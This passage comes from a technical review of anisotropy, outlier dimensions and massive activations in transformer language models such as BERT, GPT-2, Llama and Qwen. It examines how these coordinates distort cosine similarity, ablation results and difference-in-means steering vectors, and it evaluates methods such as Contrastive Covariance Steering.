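In layer 11 of BERT and layer 12 of XLNet, removing one coordinate almost completely changed which tokens looked similar. In layer 6, in the middle of GPT-2, by contrast, three coordinates supply 74% of the mean cosine, but the other 765 still account for about two thirds of the variation. This difference matters because people usually steer middle layers, while the most quoted figures come from the last few.

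XLNet's dominant coordinate in layer 12 has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were constant, the mean cosine similarity would be about 0.986. The measured value is 0.884, so the coordinate probably varies a lot from token to token, and centring alone would not remove its influence.

### Distances tell a different story

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis with Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between two hidden states. This measure is more relevant to a difference in means, since a constant offset cancels from both. This time they removed the coordinates with the highest variance. In BERT's last layer, removing one such coordinate left an $r^2$ of 0.990 for distances, while removing the largest contributor to cosine similarity left an $r^2$ of only 0.213 for cosines. The dominant coordinate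 in that layer thus seems to act mostly as an offset, which would distort raw cosines but not differences.

The middle of GPT-2 shows the reverse. In layer 9, removing three coordinates left an $r^2$ of 0.002 for distances, compared with 0.490 for cosines. The first token of each sequence is a likely reason. When sequences have 128 tokens, only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, but if the first token's values are enormous, those pairs can account for nearly all the variation in distance. Cosines are less sensitive to such pairs because they can't exceed 1, however large the values are.

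The published distance figures for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine figures to three decimals at every layer, which looks like a copying error, so only the distance figures for GPT-2 and BERT are informative.

### Position, punctuation and the model's predictions

Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the dominant coordinates over 10,000 Wikipedia tokens to see what these coordinates respond to. The values often fell into separate clusters, with full stops or first tokens apart from everything else. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were. Pairs of later tokens averaged 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

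They then tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also dominate the model's behaviour. In each of the last four layers, they set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The dominant coordinates often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their share of the cosine similarity would suggest.

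Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each coordinate through the weights that a model applies after it rescales the hidden state, so a huge coordinate still affected the rescaling and therefore the size of every other coordinate that the next layer receives. The test shows that the model makes little direct use of the coordinate's value, but not that the coordinate has no effect.

If the dominant coordinates mostly follow position and punctuation, correcting for them should bring similarity closer to meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this against human ratings of 4,577 word pairs, averaging each word's vector over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences containing it. Standardisation, which centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation, improved agreement with the ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2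 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have exceptionally high variance. After standardisation, late layers agreed with the ratings about as well as middle layers or better, so the uncorrected similarity measure had caused the apparent loss of word meaning near the output.

The same correction undermines Ethayarajh's conclusion about GPT-2. With the five largest contributors removed, in every layer of all four transformers, mean cosines were at most 0.25 and occurrences of the same word remained clearly more alike than random words.

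### Word frequency

Full stops are common tokens, so some of these effects might come from frequency rather than punctuation. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied two outlier dimensions in BERT and two in RoBERTa. They ran a Wikipedia-based test set through each model and correlated the magnitude of these dimensions with how often each token appears in text like the pre-training data. The correlations were much higher than for random dimensions, but they varied by layer. One of BERT's outliers correlated most strongly with frequency in layers 4 to 6, and the other in the earliest layers. Leaving out BERT's special markers for the start and end of a text did not change the overall pattern.

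Tokens with large values in these coordinates also tended to receive more attention from the rest of the text. This fits the finding that BERT's attention often goes to markers and punctuation.

Puccetti and colleagues then tried to establish causation by training three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. The first was trained on ordinary text with a separator after every sentence. The second was trained on text with a separator only every 256 tokens, about a tenth as often. For the third, they replaced many occurrences of frequent words with rare ones. To measure how strongly each model relied on its outliers, they disabled one outlier at a time and tested the model's accuracy at predicting whether one sentence follows from another.

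| Training text | Accuracy of the full model | With the most damaging outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Far fewer separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Frequent words partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Flattening the word frequencies nearly removed the effect, but it also produced a worse model, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the change. The second model's result is harder to explain by word frequency. If frequent separators drive outliers, making them rarer should have reduced the damage, but the damage more than doubled. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its one remaining harmful outlier, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

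The outliers may instead come from position vectors. Hämmerl and colleagues recount that when Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa without position vectors in 2021, the outliers disappeared, though the model became much worse at predicting words. Puccetti and colleagues think both mechanisms may operate, since the two outliers in each model behave differently across layers.

For a steering vector, why a coordinate correlates with word frequency matters less than the fact that it does. If the examples of formal writing contain more rare words than the casual ones, that coordinate will have a different average in the two groups, and a steering vector computed as the difference in means will include it. Matching the texts for length or punctuation wouldn't prevent this.

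### Multilingual models

The large coordinate in XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2019, stays large across layers but changes sign. Hämmerl and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each sentence and found that coordinate 588 had a mean of −15.2 in layer 8 and 17.9 in the last layer, though they measured the two layers on different sets of sentences. In the last layer, the mean cosine similarity between random pairs of sentences was 0.99, and this coordinate contributed 0.89 of that total.

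In the last layer of multilingual BERT (2018), the anisotropy is spread across many coordinates. The mean cosine there was 0.61, and no coordinate contributed more than 0.03. In layer 8, two coordinates contributed 0.55 of a mean cosine of 0.73. A check for individual outlier coordinates would therefore catch the problem in layer 8 but miss it in the last layer.

Anisotropy also depended on the language. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, random pairs of sentences had a mean cosine of 0.49 in English and 0.69 in Swahili. In a version of XLM-R trained specifically to compare sentences, the mean ranged from 0.17 in English to 0.59 in Swahili. A cosine of 0.6 in that model would be about average for two unrelated Swahili sentences but far above average for two unrelated English ones. Hämmerl and colleagues see a rough link between anisotropy and the amount of training text in each language,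 although Sundanese, with even less text than Swahili, had lower values.

A coordinate's share of the average similarity can be a poor guide to its effect on rankings. In layer 8 of XLM-R, coordinate 588 supplied most of the similarity between these sentence vectors, but deleting it raised accuracy at finding translations only from 50.4% to 53.0%. Deleting 18 large coordinates raised it to 60.1%.

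### Massive activations in Llama and Qwen

In the left-to-right decoder models that researchers now steer, the first token can attend only to itself. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary item first and checked for massive activations. They tested seven models from the Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 (2024), Qwen2.5 (2024) and Qwen3 (2025) generations. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of vocabulary items produced massive activations in first position, but they rarely did so later in a text. The exceptions in first position were mainly rare characters whose starting vectors had hardly changed during training.

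So the effect comes from position and has almost nothing to do with which word comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace it through the model as follows. With only itself to attend to, the first token passes through attention as if through a fixed linear map, the same for every text. In the early layers this map turns its hidden state toward one particular direction $s$. A feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, then adds to certain coordinates $k$ an amount of roughly

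$$\lambda_k (s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the hidden state after rescaling and $\lambda_k$ is very large for those few coordinates. Because the projection onto $s$ is squared, tokens that point somewhat toward $s$ gain little and tokens that point strongly toward it gain an enormous amount. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they jump together and in nearly fixed proportions.

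After the jump, the hidden states of these tokens have cosines close to 1 with one another, much like those of first tokens in GPT-2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the jump happens in a single layer, and reports that the amplified token's activations become hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens.

In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the values appear in layer 7 and remain until the last two layers cancel them. Measurements of the final hidden states would therefore largely miss them, even though they are present in almost every layer where someone might add a steering vector. They also seem hard to train away. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models that were given a separate channel to keep the same first-token outlier out of the residual stream, and that rebuilt the outlier in that channel.

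Full stops and line breaks can go through a similar process. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, rescaling in the early layers makes the starting vectors of these delimiter tokens unusually large. Attention heads then direct most of a delimiter's attention to itself, whatever came before it. The delimiter is then in nearly the same situation as a first token, and the feed-forward block amplifies it too.

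This need not happen at every delimiter. In the 2024 measurements of LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appeared at the *first* full stop or line break, not at every one. The median across delimiters could therefore be ordinary even if a few have extreme values. If one delimiter in 20 has a value of 1,000 and the others have a value of 1, the median is 1, but the mean, which a difference in means uses, is about 51.

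In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 studies. They list the usual attention sinks as the special start and separator markers in BERT-type models, and as initial tokens, delimiters and words with little meaning in current decoders. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found that the first position receives about 40% of attention in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B (2024).

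After the first token, position probably affects hidden states more in GPT-2 than in newer models. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token at the start. Adler and colleagues found that several attention heads in its first layers write this information back into the residual stream. For a given word, position explained more than half of the variation in these heads' output. Llama and Gemma 2 instead encode position by rotating vectors inside attention, which keeps absolute position out of the content that heads copy. The GPT-2 findings on position may therefore not hold for later tokens in these models.

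Tuomi notes that in models with strong massive activations, the mean hidden state, and therefore the shared offset, concentrates on the coordinates where those activations occur. This depends partly on which tokens are included in the mean. In LLaMA2-7B, where one coordinate reaches 2,000 at the first token, that token alone adds about 16 to the coordinate's average over a 128-token text, roughly 80 times the median magnitude of 0.2. Leaving out the first token would produce a very different offset, so centring would have a different effect.

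### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

In frequency-based explanations, anisotropy arises because language has a few very common tokens and many rare ones, and training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in a shared direction. If so, models without large word vocabularies should be much less anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, tested language models that read characters or bytes. All of them had at least one clearly anisotropic layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than the rest.

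They also found anisotropy in speech and image models. In three speech models, every layer had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Most of the image transformers had clearly anisotropic layers, but most of the convolutional image networks, which don't rely mainly on attention, did not.

Godey and colleagues looked for a cause in the architecture by feeding random token vectors plus a common offset into an untrained transformer layer like BERT's. At every offset size, the outputs had slightly higher cosines with one another than the inputs did. Larger offsets also made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. They suggest that training may favour such sharp attention and so encourage an offset, but acknowledge that an untrained layer can't establish this. The 2024 version nevertheless has a firmer title, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*.

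Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large models in Pythia, a family of decoder language models from 2023, have isotropic embedding spaces, meaning that their vectors spread evenly around the origin. Godey and colleagues also found exceptions, including an image transformer, MiT, that was isotropic in every layer.

If "inherent" means unavoidable, Machina and Mercer are right that anisotropy is not inherent to transformers, because one isotropic transformer is enough to show it. Godey and colleagues make a good case for the weaker claim that the architecture tends toward anisotropy even without a skewed vocabulary. The two papers conflict mainly in their titles, since this tendency allows exceptions.

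Godey and colleagues also argue that a shared offset does not explain all anisotropy, because in several models the length of the mean hidden state failed to rise and fall with the mean cosine across layers. This test is weak. For independent random pairs, the mean cosine is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(h, h')] = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{h}{|h|}\right]\right|^2,$$

the squared length of the average hidden state after rescaling each one to length 1. Anisotropy in this sense always amounts to an offset relative to the vectors' lengths. A layer with a longer mean can still be less anisotropic if its hidden states are longer too.

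The formula also allows Phi-2, a decoder from 2023, to be compared with the earlier models. In Tuomi's measurements, its mean hidden states were 0.33 to 0.44 times as long as typical ones, which implies a mean cosine of roughly 0.11 to 0.19 if the lengths of hidden states don't vary much. That is far below the 0.6 of GPT-2's middle layers, so anyone who plans to steer a model should measure the mean cosine in that model, at the layer they plan to steer.

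### From similarity scores to steering vectors

Almost all of these measurements describe single hidden states or pairs of them, while a steering vector is a difference between averages. A coordinate that has the same value in every hidden state can therefore dominate the cosine similarity between any two states and still cancel out of the steering vector.

The measurements also depend on which tokens are sampled. Timkey and van Schijndel sampled from all positions, so their pairs include first tokens and full stops, while Contrastive Activation Addition uses only the last token of each prompt. If every prompt has the same ending, a coordinate that responds to full stops may have almost the same value in both groups of prompts, even if it dominates similarity in ordinary text.

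Even a large component along one of these coordinates might not misdirect steering. Suppose the coordinate accounts for half the squared length of a steering vector of length 1, and the model ignores it. The rest of the vector then has length 0.71, so steering is about 29% weaker than intended but still pushes the other coordinates in the right direction. If the model uses the coordinate, the same component could change behaviour in unrelated ways. The ablation in GPT-2 doesn't show which will happen, because setting a coordinate to zero is a different change from moving it further from zero.

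Cosine losses are closer to what these studies measured because they also use cosine similarity. In layer 11 of XLNet, the cosine between unrelated tokens averages 0.981, and nearly all of that comes from one coordinate. A loss that raises this cosine could therefore add at most 0.019 on average. But the starting cosine doesn't determine whether training would enlarge that coordinate or bring the content of the texts closer together.

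A simple first check on a steering vector is to compute the share of its squared length that lies in each coordinate $i$, which is $v_i^2/|v|^2$. If the coordinates with the largest shares also vary with position, punctuation or frequency, one can set those coordinates to zero, rescale the vector to its original length, and compare how the two versions affect the model's answers. A large share alone is weak evidence of a problem, because the concept may itself affect that coordinate.

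## What happens when outlier dimensions are removed or changed

A coordinate that dominates cosine similarity could be noise, or the model could depend on it. Researchers test this by changing the coordinate while the model runs and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. The result depends heavily on the replacement value and on how many layers they change.

### Disabling a few coordinates

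*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) looked for coordinates with extreme weights in the rescaling step at the end of each BERT layer. BERT-base had two such coordinates out of 768, numbers 308 and 381. Setting their weights to zero in every layer raised the model's loss at predicting masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, disabling two outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

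They also disabled BERT's two outliers after fine-tuning it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Its score for rating how similar two sentences are fell by 44.1 points, and its score for judging grammar fell by 32.3. Disabling coordinate 308 alone lowered the similarity score by 23.4 points and the grammar score by 2.2, while disabling 381 alone lowered similarity by 4.4 and grammar by 22.2.

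These results seem to conflict with those of Timkey and van Schijndel, who zeroed dominant coordinates in one late layer at a time and barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The number of layers probably explains much of the difference. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two coordinates throughout XLNet, its loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4. In BERT, disabling the outliers in the last layer alone did no harm, but the loss grew as they included earlier layers. GPT-2 was sturdier. Disabling its most important coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, although disabling six made its perplexity more than 300 times higher. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

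The damage also depends on whether the model is fine-tuned before or after the outliers are disabled. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both of BERT's outlier dimensions before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points. A model fine-tuned with these dimensions relies on them, but BERT can learn the tasks without them. Training methods that regulate isotropy also let a model adapt, so their results can't show what deletion would do to a finished model.

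*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) found that outlier dimensions persist through fine-tuning, and that the value of a single outlier dimension can be enough to complete a task with few errors. Such a dimension clearly isn't just noise. But fine-tuning may have made a dimension with already large values encode the answer, so this result doesn't show that the dimension represented anything related to the task beforehand.

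### How a vital value can carry almost no information

Massive activations are a different case, because their values hardly depend on the text. Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and perplexity became infinite. Zeroing four values of ordinary size had no effect. When they instead set the four massive activations to their averages over 100 other texts, accuracy was 68.94%.

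Setting an outlier value to zero tests whether the model depends on it at all. Replacing it with its average removes only its variation between texts, which tests whether the model uses that variation. LLaMA2-7B depends on these values but barely uses their variation, so they act like a constant term in an equation.

Massive activations are nearly constant only relative to their size. The largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, which is only 5.5% of its mean but more than 200 times the standard deviation of the ordinary values that Sun and colleagues measured. This variation could add noise to a steering vector computed from tokens with massive activations, even though it doesn't affect the model's output.

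The constant matters because an attention head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. The head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token, and turns the results into shares of attention that must add up to 1. When no token is relevant, a token with a fixed key can absorb the attention. If the vector that the head copies from that token is also fixed, the head adds the same constant every time.

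Rescaling makes the key nearly fixed. Suppose the first token has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in two coordinates and about 0.5 in the other 4,094. The root-mean-square size of the vector is about 46, so rescaling shrinks the ordinary values to about 0.01, which removes almost all information about the token's identity. If someone sets the two large values to zero, rescaling instead raises the ordinary values to about 1, over 90 times larger than when the large values are kept, and every later layer receives a very different first token.

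Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. The model performed as well as the standard version but developed no massive activations. Massive activations seem to develop during training because they supply a constant that the architecture otherwise lacks.

Not every model breaks when its massive activations are zeroed. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wide range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text.

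| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the values with their average was safe in all of these models, but the effect of zeroing them varied enormously, even within one model family. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict the effect, though zeroing tended to do more harm in models where the values appear suddenly, stay flat and then disappear suddenly.

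One possible reason is that the experiment removed the values only at the layer where they first appear. In OPT the values build up over many layers, so later layers may restore them. The unchanged perplexity of OPT-6.7B is therefore weak evidence that the model could do without massive activations altogether.

### Intervening where massive activations arise

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* locates the jump in activation size at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B, it occurred at the same layer whether the input had about 10 tokens or more than 1,000. When the researchers removed that layer's feed-forward block, the first token's values still rose in the middle of the network but then faded. When they removed only the rescaling step before the block, massive activations remained but were much smaller.

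They then masked (set to zero) coordinates of the first token in the input to attention, after the layer where the jump occurs. They compared three ways of choosing the coordinates in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, on a two-choice test of physical common sense (PIQA) and a mostly four-choice science test (ARC-Challenge).

| Coordinates masked | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 86.7% |
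| Random | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Largest values | 49.2% | 29.1% |
| Largest rescaling weights | 81.0% | 87.5% |

Masking the largest values reduced the model's performance to roughly chance. Masking every coordinate of the first token had nearly the same effect (49.4% and 29.7%), so the largest values appear to be almost all that matters about this token for attention. Random masks also greatly reduced performance, perhaps because they covered enough coordinates to include some of the largest.

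The gains in the last row are less convincing because the researchers used the proportion of coordinates that had scored best on each test, and the same method slightly lowered both scores in Llama-3.1-8B when they applied it without further training. As with BERT, training made deletion much less harmful. Qwen3-4B averaged 62.2% over five tests when they fine-tuned it with the whole first token masked, 64.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 37.9% when they applied the mask only after fine-tuning.

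Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B to a single input coordinate. The activations come from the second layer's feed-forward block. In the rescaled vector that enters this block, coordinate 894 is about 8.8 for the first token, while every other coordinate is below 2 in absolute value. To test whether the position matters, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value to a chosen coordinate. Massive activations appeared when the value was at 894 but not when it was at 0 or 1742.

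This happens because each internal unit of the block computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes the first through a gate that blocks most negative values, and multiplies the results. If one input $x$ is very large, both sums are roughly proportional to it, so the output grows as $x^2$. For coordinate 894, a single unit accounts for nearly all of this growth, and its output goes mainly to the coordinates with massive activations.

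This refines the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which the output depends on a squared projection onto one direction. Their derivation assumes that the gate lets nearly everything through for these tokens. Mao and colleagues found that this assumption was approximately true in only one of six models, LLaMA-2-7B.

They then ran ten ordinary sentences through LLaMA-3.2-1B, changing only coordinate 894 of the first token, and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 at the original value of 8.8. It stayed near that level for values down to −2.5 and fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations also disappeared.

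Setting the coordinate to zero therefore had almost no effect on attention, and someone who only zeroed it would have concluded that it doesn't matter. This result also fits poorly with the claim that the coordinate has to be large to trigger massive activations. Perhaps the first token's other coordinates are enough to keep the gate open until coordinate 894 becomes strongly negative.

The remaining share of 0.46 is also smaller than it looks. Early tokens have few others to attend to, so the first token would get an average share of 0.29 in a ten-token sentence even if every token spread its attention evenly. The change weakened the attention sink, but Mao and colleagues didn't measure whether it also made the model's predictions worse.

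### Steering through the largest coordinates

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that large coordinates are specialised parts of the model that represent subject matter. They zeroed one coordinate at a time in every layer and measured accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test covering 57 subjects. In Qwen-3-8B, zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered average accuracy from 73.30% to 21.97%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, accuracy fell from 56.53% to 41.97%.

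Picking the worst of thousands of coordinates on the same 50 questions per subject used to measure the effect exaggerates it somewhat. Ranking coordinates by their average size on separate prompts gives a fairer estimate. Zeroing the top-ranked coordinate lowered the score by 11.4 points in Gemma and 37.6 in Qwen, so both models do depend on that coordinate.

It is less clear whether these coordinates represent subject matter. Some seem to follow content. In Gemma, coordinate 2106 is highest on words such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and 1046 responds to numbers and mathematical symbols. But 1645 follows the question format ("Answer", "questions"), and 1068 follows words like "the" and "is". The top-ranked coordinate, 334, is higher on "biology" and "mathematics" than on most words, but its value is about 2,044 at the marker that opens every prompt, whatever the subject. Coordinate 535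 has a value of 932 at that marker and at most about 15 elsewhere in the four prompts that Roh and colleagues show.

The ranking averages over tokens, so a huge constant at the first token can be enough to put a coordinate near the top. In a 100-token prompt, a value of 932 at one token adds 9.3 to the average, and the tenth-ranked coordinate for biology scores only 11.0. Zeroing can't show whether a coordinate matters because of its constant or because of the information it carries, since it removes both. Replacing values with their averages would have been a better test. One control does support some specialisation. Zeroing the third-ranked coordinate for a subject lowered Gemma's score by 5.2 points, compared with 1.9 points for the third-ranked coordinate of a random other subject.

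Roh and colleagues also built a steering vector for each subject by subtracting the model's hidden states on prompts it answered incorrectly from those on prompts it answered correctly. They compared adding the whole vector with adding only its 100 to 500 highest-ranked coordinates, out of 2,304.

| Method in Gemma-2-2B-IT | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole vector | 1.51 points |
| Top 100 coordinates | 1.47 |
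| Top 500 coordinates | 2.07 |
| Best number of coordinates for each subject | 3.09 |

The headline result is 3.09 points for the restricted vector against 1.51 for the whole vector, with the restricted vector ahead in 34 subjects and behind in 5. Both figures use the best setting for each subject, chosen on the same questions used for scoring. The restricted method had 50 combinations of strength and size, while the whole vector had 10 strengths. One question is worth 2 points in a subject's score, so the extra choices alone could produce much of the gap. With the size fixed, the restricted vector's advantage is at most 0.56 points, or about 16 of the 2,850 questions.

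Using 100 coordinates worked about as well as using all 2,304, which is probably the more informative result. A few large coordinates seem to produce most of this vector's effect, so deleting them as presumed noise could remove much of that effect. A separate test on refusals supports this, since steering random coordinates was much less effective than steering the highest-ranked ones.

The vector may still contain a length effect. It averages over all tokens in a prompt, so if the correctly answered prompts had 80 tokens and the others had 100, the opening marker alone would create a difference of about 5 in coordinate 334. The restricted method would keep this coordinate because it ranks first.

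### Ignoring a coordinate and deleting it

Leaving a coordinate out of a cosine, or setting it to zero in a steering vector, doesn't remove it from the model's hidden states, so the harm done by deleting it from the running model is no reason to keep it in a similarity measure. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing the massive activations breaks the model, but a comparison of two texts would lose almost nothing by ignoring them, because the model doesn't use their variation.

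Before ignoring a coordinate, the more relevant test is to replace it with its average in the running model. First tokens and later tokens should have separate averages, as in Owen and colleagues' experiments, because using a single average would itself be a drastic change. If the model's answers stay the same, the coordinate's variation probably doesn't affect them, and the coordinate can be left out of the direction. If the answers get worse, the coordinate may carry part of the concept or other information the model needs.

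Removing a direction from every hidden state can greatly change tokens with massive activations, even when the direction overlaps only slightly with the outlier coordinate. Suppose we remove a direction $v$ of length 1 by subtracting $(v \cdot h)\,v$, and $v$ has a component of 0.1 along a coordinate that equals 2,557 at the first token. That coordinate alone contributes about 256 to $v \cdot h$. The subtraction then lowers the coordinate by only 1%, but changes the token's other coordinates by a vector of length 254, about eight times the length of their ordinary content if they are typically around 0.5. Setting that component of $v$ to zero first, or leaving tokens with massive activations out of the intervention, avoids this.

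## Experiments on what steering vectors pick up

Zeroing a coordinate or subtracting a topic from a steering vector requires knowing beforehand which part of the vector is wrong, and people usually don't. In the topic experiment of Xenos and colleagues, subtracting the topic direction raised the topic-skewed vector's score from 0.306 to 0.583, but this required topic labels. Their own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, doesn't need labels. On the same skewed examples, it produced a vector that scored 0.543, achieving about 86% of the improvement that subtraction gave. The vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.071, compared with 0.849 for the uncorrected vector.

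The examples caused the fault in this experiment, so the result isn't evidence that anisotropy harms steering. It does show that the geometry of other concepts' examples can help remove something a vector has picked up by accident.

### How Contrastive Covariance Steering works

The method treats variation that many concepts share as probably irrelevant to any one of them. Let $\mu_c$ be the average hidden state of the examples of concept $c$, and let $\mu_G$ be the average of all these averages. The uncorrected vector for a target concept $t$ is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$. For each concept, the method also computes a scatter matrix,

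$$S_c = \text{mean of } (h - \mu_G)(h - \mu_G)^\top = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top,$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance within the concept. For a direction $w$ of length 1, $w^\top S_c\, w$ is the average squared distance of the concept's hidden states from $\mu_G$ along $w$. It is large if they vary a lot along $w$ or all lie to one side.

The method then looks for $k$ directions, at right angles to one another, along which the target's scatter is large and the other concepts' scatter is small. If these directions are the columns of $W$, it maximises

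$$\mathrm{tr}(W^\top A_t W), \qquad A_t = S_t - r \cdot (\text{mean of } S_c \text{ over the other concepts}),$$

where the number $r$ sets the penalty for variation in other concepts. The solution is the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues, so no training is necessary. The steering vector is the part of $\delta_t$ that lies within these directions, $v_t = WW^\top\delta_t$.

The earlier sport example, with noise in both coordinates, shows what this does. The first coordinate follows the concept and the second follows the topic, and the skewed examples gave a difference in means of (1, 2.4), whose cosine with the concept was only 0.38. Suppose there are many other concepts, each with sport in half its texts. The scatter matrices are then

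$$S_t = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2.4 \\ 2.4 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{other}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $r = 1$ the two 10s cancel, and the top eigenvector has a cosine of 0.78 with the concept. It still points partly toward sport because sport and the concept occur together in the target's texts, which leaves the off-diagonal entries at 2.4. With $r = 3$ the cosine rises to 0.99.

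But a larger $r$ is not always better. With $r = 3$, the top eigenvalue in the example is −0.70, so a third coordinate in which nothing varied would have an eigenvalue of 0 and rank above it. With $k = 1$, the method would then select that coordinate and return a vector of length zero. When Xenos and colleagues tuned $r$ for AxBench concepts, the selected values ranged from 0 to 300.

The same penalty could reduce noise from an outlier dimension, which is a geometric fault. If an outlier has a standard deviation of 200 in every concept, its entry in $A_t$ is about −80,000 with $r = 3$, so the method discards it. With $r = 1$ the variances should cancel, but with 1,000 texts the estimate of a variance of 40,000 has a standard error of about 1,800. A concept shift of length 4 contributes only 16, so the outlier could rank first by chance. Xenos and colleagues did not test this case, and some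 of the method's gains on ordinary data might come from correcting geometry.

### Results without a planted topic

Xenos and colleagues compared their method with six other steering methods on AxBench concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Their method scored highest of the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. On AxBench, it beat the ordinary difference in means by 0.36 to 0.47 points on a scale that runs to 2. Most of this gain came from the projection, which added 0.28 to 0.36 points when they applied it to the ordinary difference in means. Ordinary example sets therefore seem to contain a lot of harmful variation even when nobody adds it deliberately.

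Xenos and colleagues give an example of what that variation can be, using the concept of date-related programming in Qwen3-8B. They multiplied each steering vector by the model's output vectors to see which words scored highest. The top words for the difference in means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". After the projection, they were pieces of date-handling code, such as "=datetime" and ".strftime". Xenos and colleagues selected this example, and the contrast was weaker for the emotion of surprise, where "wow" already scored highly with the uncorrected vector.

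The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Xenos and colleagues tuned $k$ and $r$ for each concept, while the difference in means has only a strength to tune. With $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ for every concept, the method's AxBench scores fell by 0.14 to 0.19, but it still beat every other method in 10 of the 12 combinations. In 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, the tuning selected $r = 0$, which removes the penalty on other concepts, so any gain in those cases must have another cause.

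The advantage also shrinks when the text must be fluent and relevant. With no quality requirement, the method raised AxBench scores by 404% over the unsteered models, compared with 198% for the best competing method. When Xenos and colleagues required fluency and relevance ratings of at least 1.5 out of 2, the gains were 184% and 138% on the 32 concepts for which every method qualified. At a threshold of 1.6, they were 91% and 87%, on only 11 concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better than any steering method on AxBench.

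The method needs only a few examples of other concepts. Five to ten gave most of the benefit, and the score peaked at 20 and fell at 50. A more basic limit follows from the algebra. The method keeps variation from any topic that all the target's examples share and no other concept's examples contain.

### Examples that move the wrong way

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested Contrastive Activation Addition on multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. As Braun recounts, they found that steering moved a substantial share of examples away from the intended behaviour, which an average improvement can hide. A bias toward particular answer tokens explained part of this. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the datasets.

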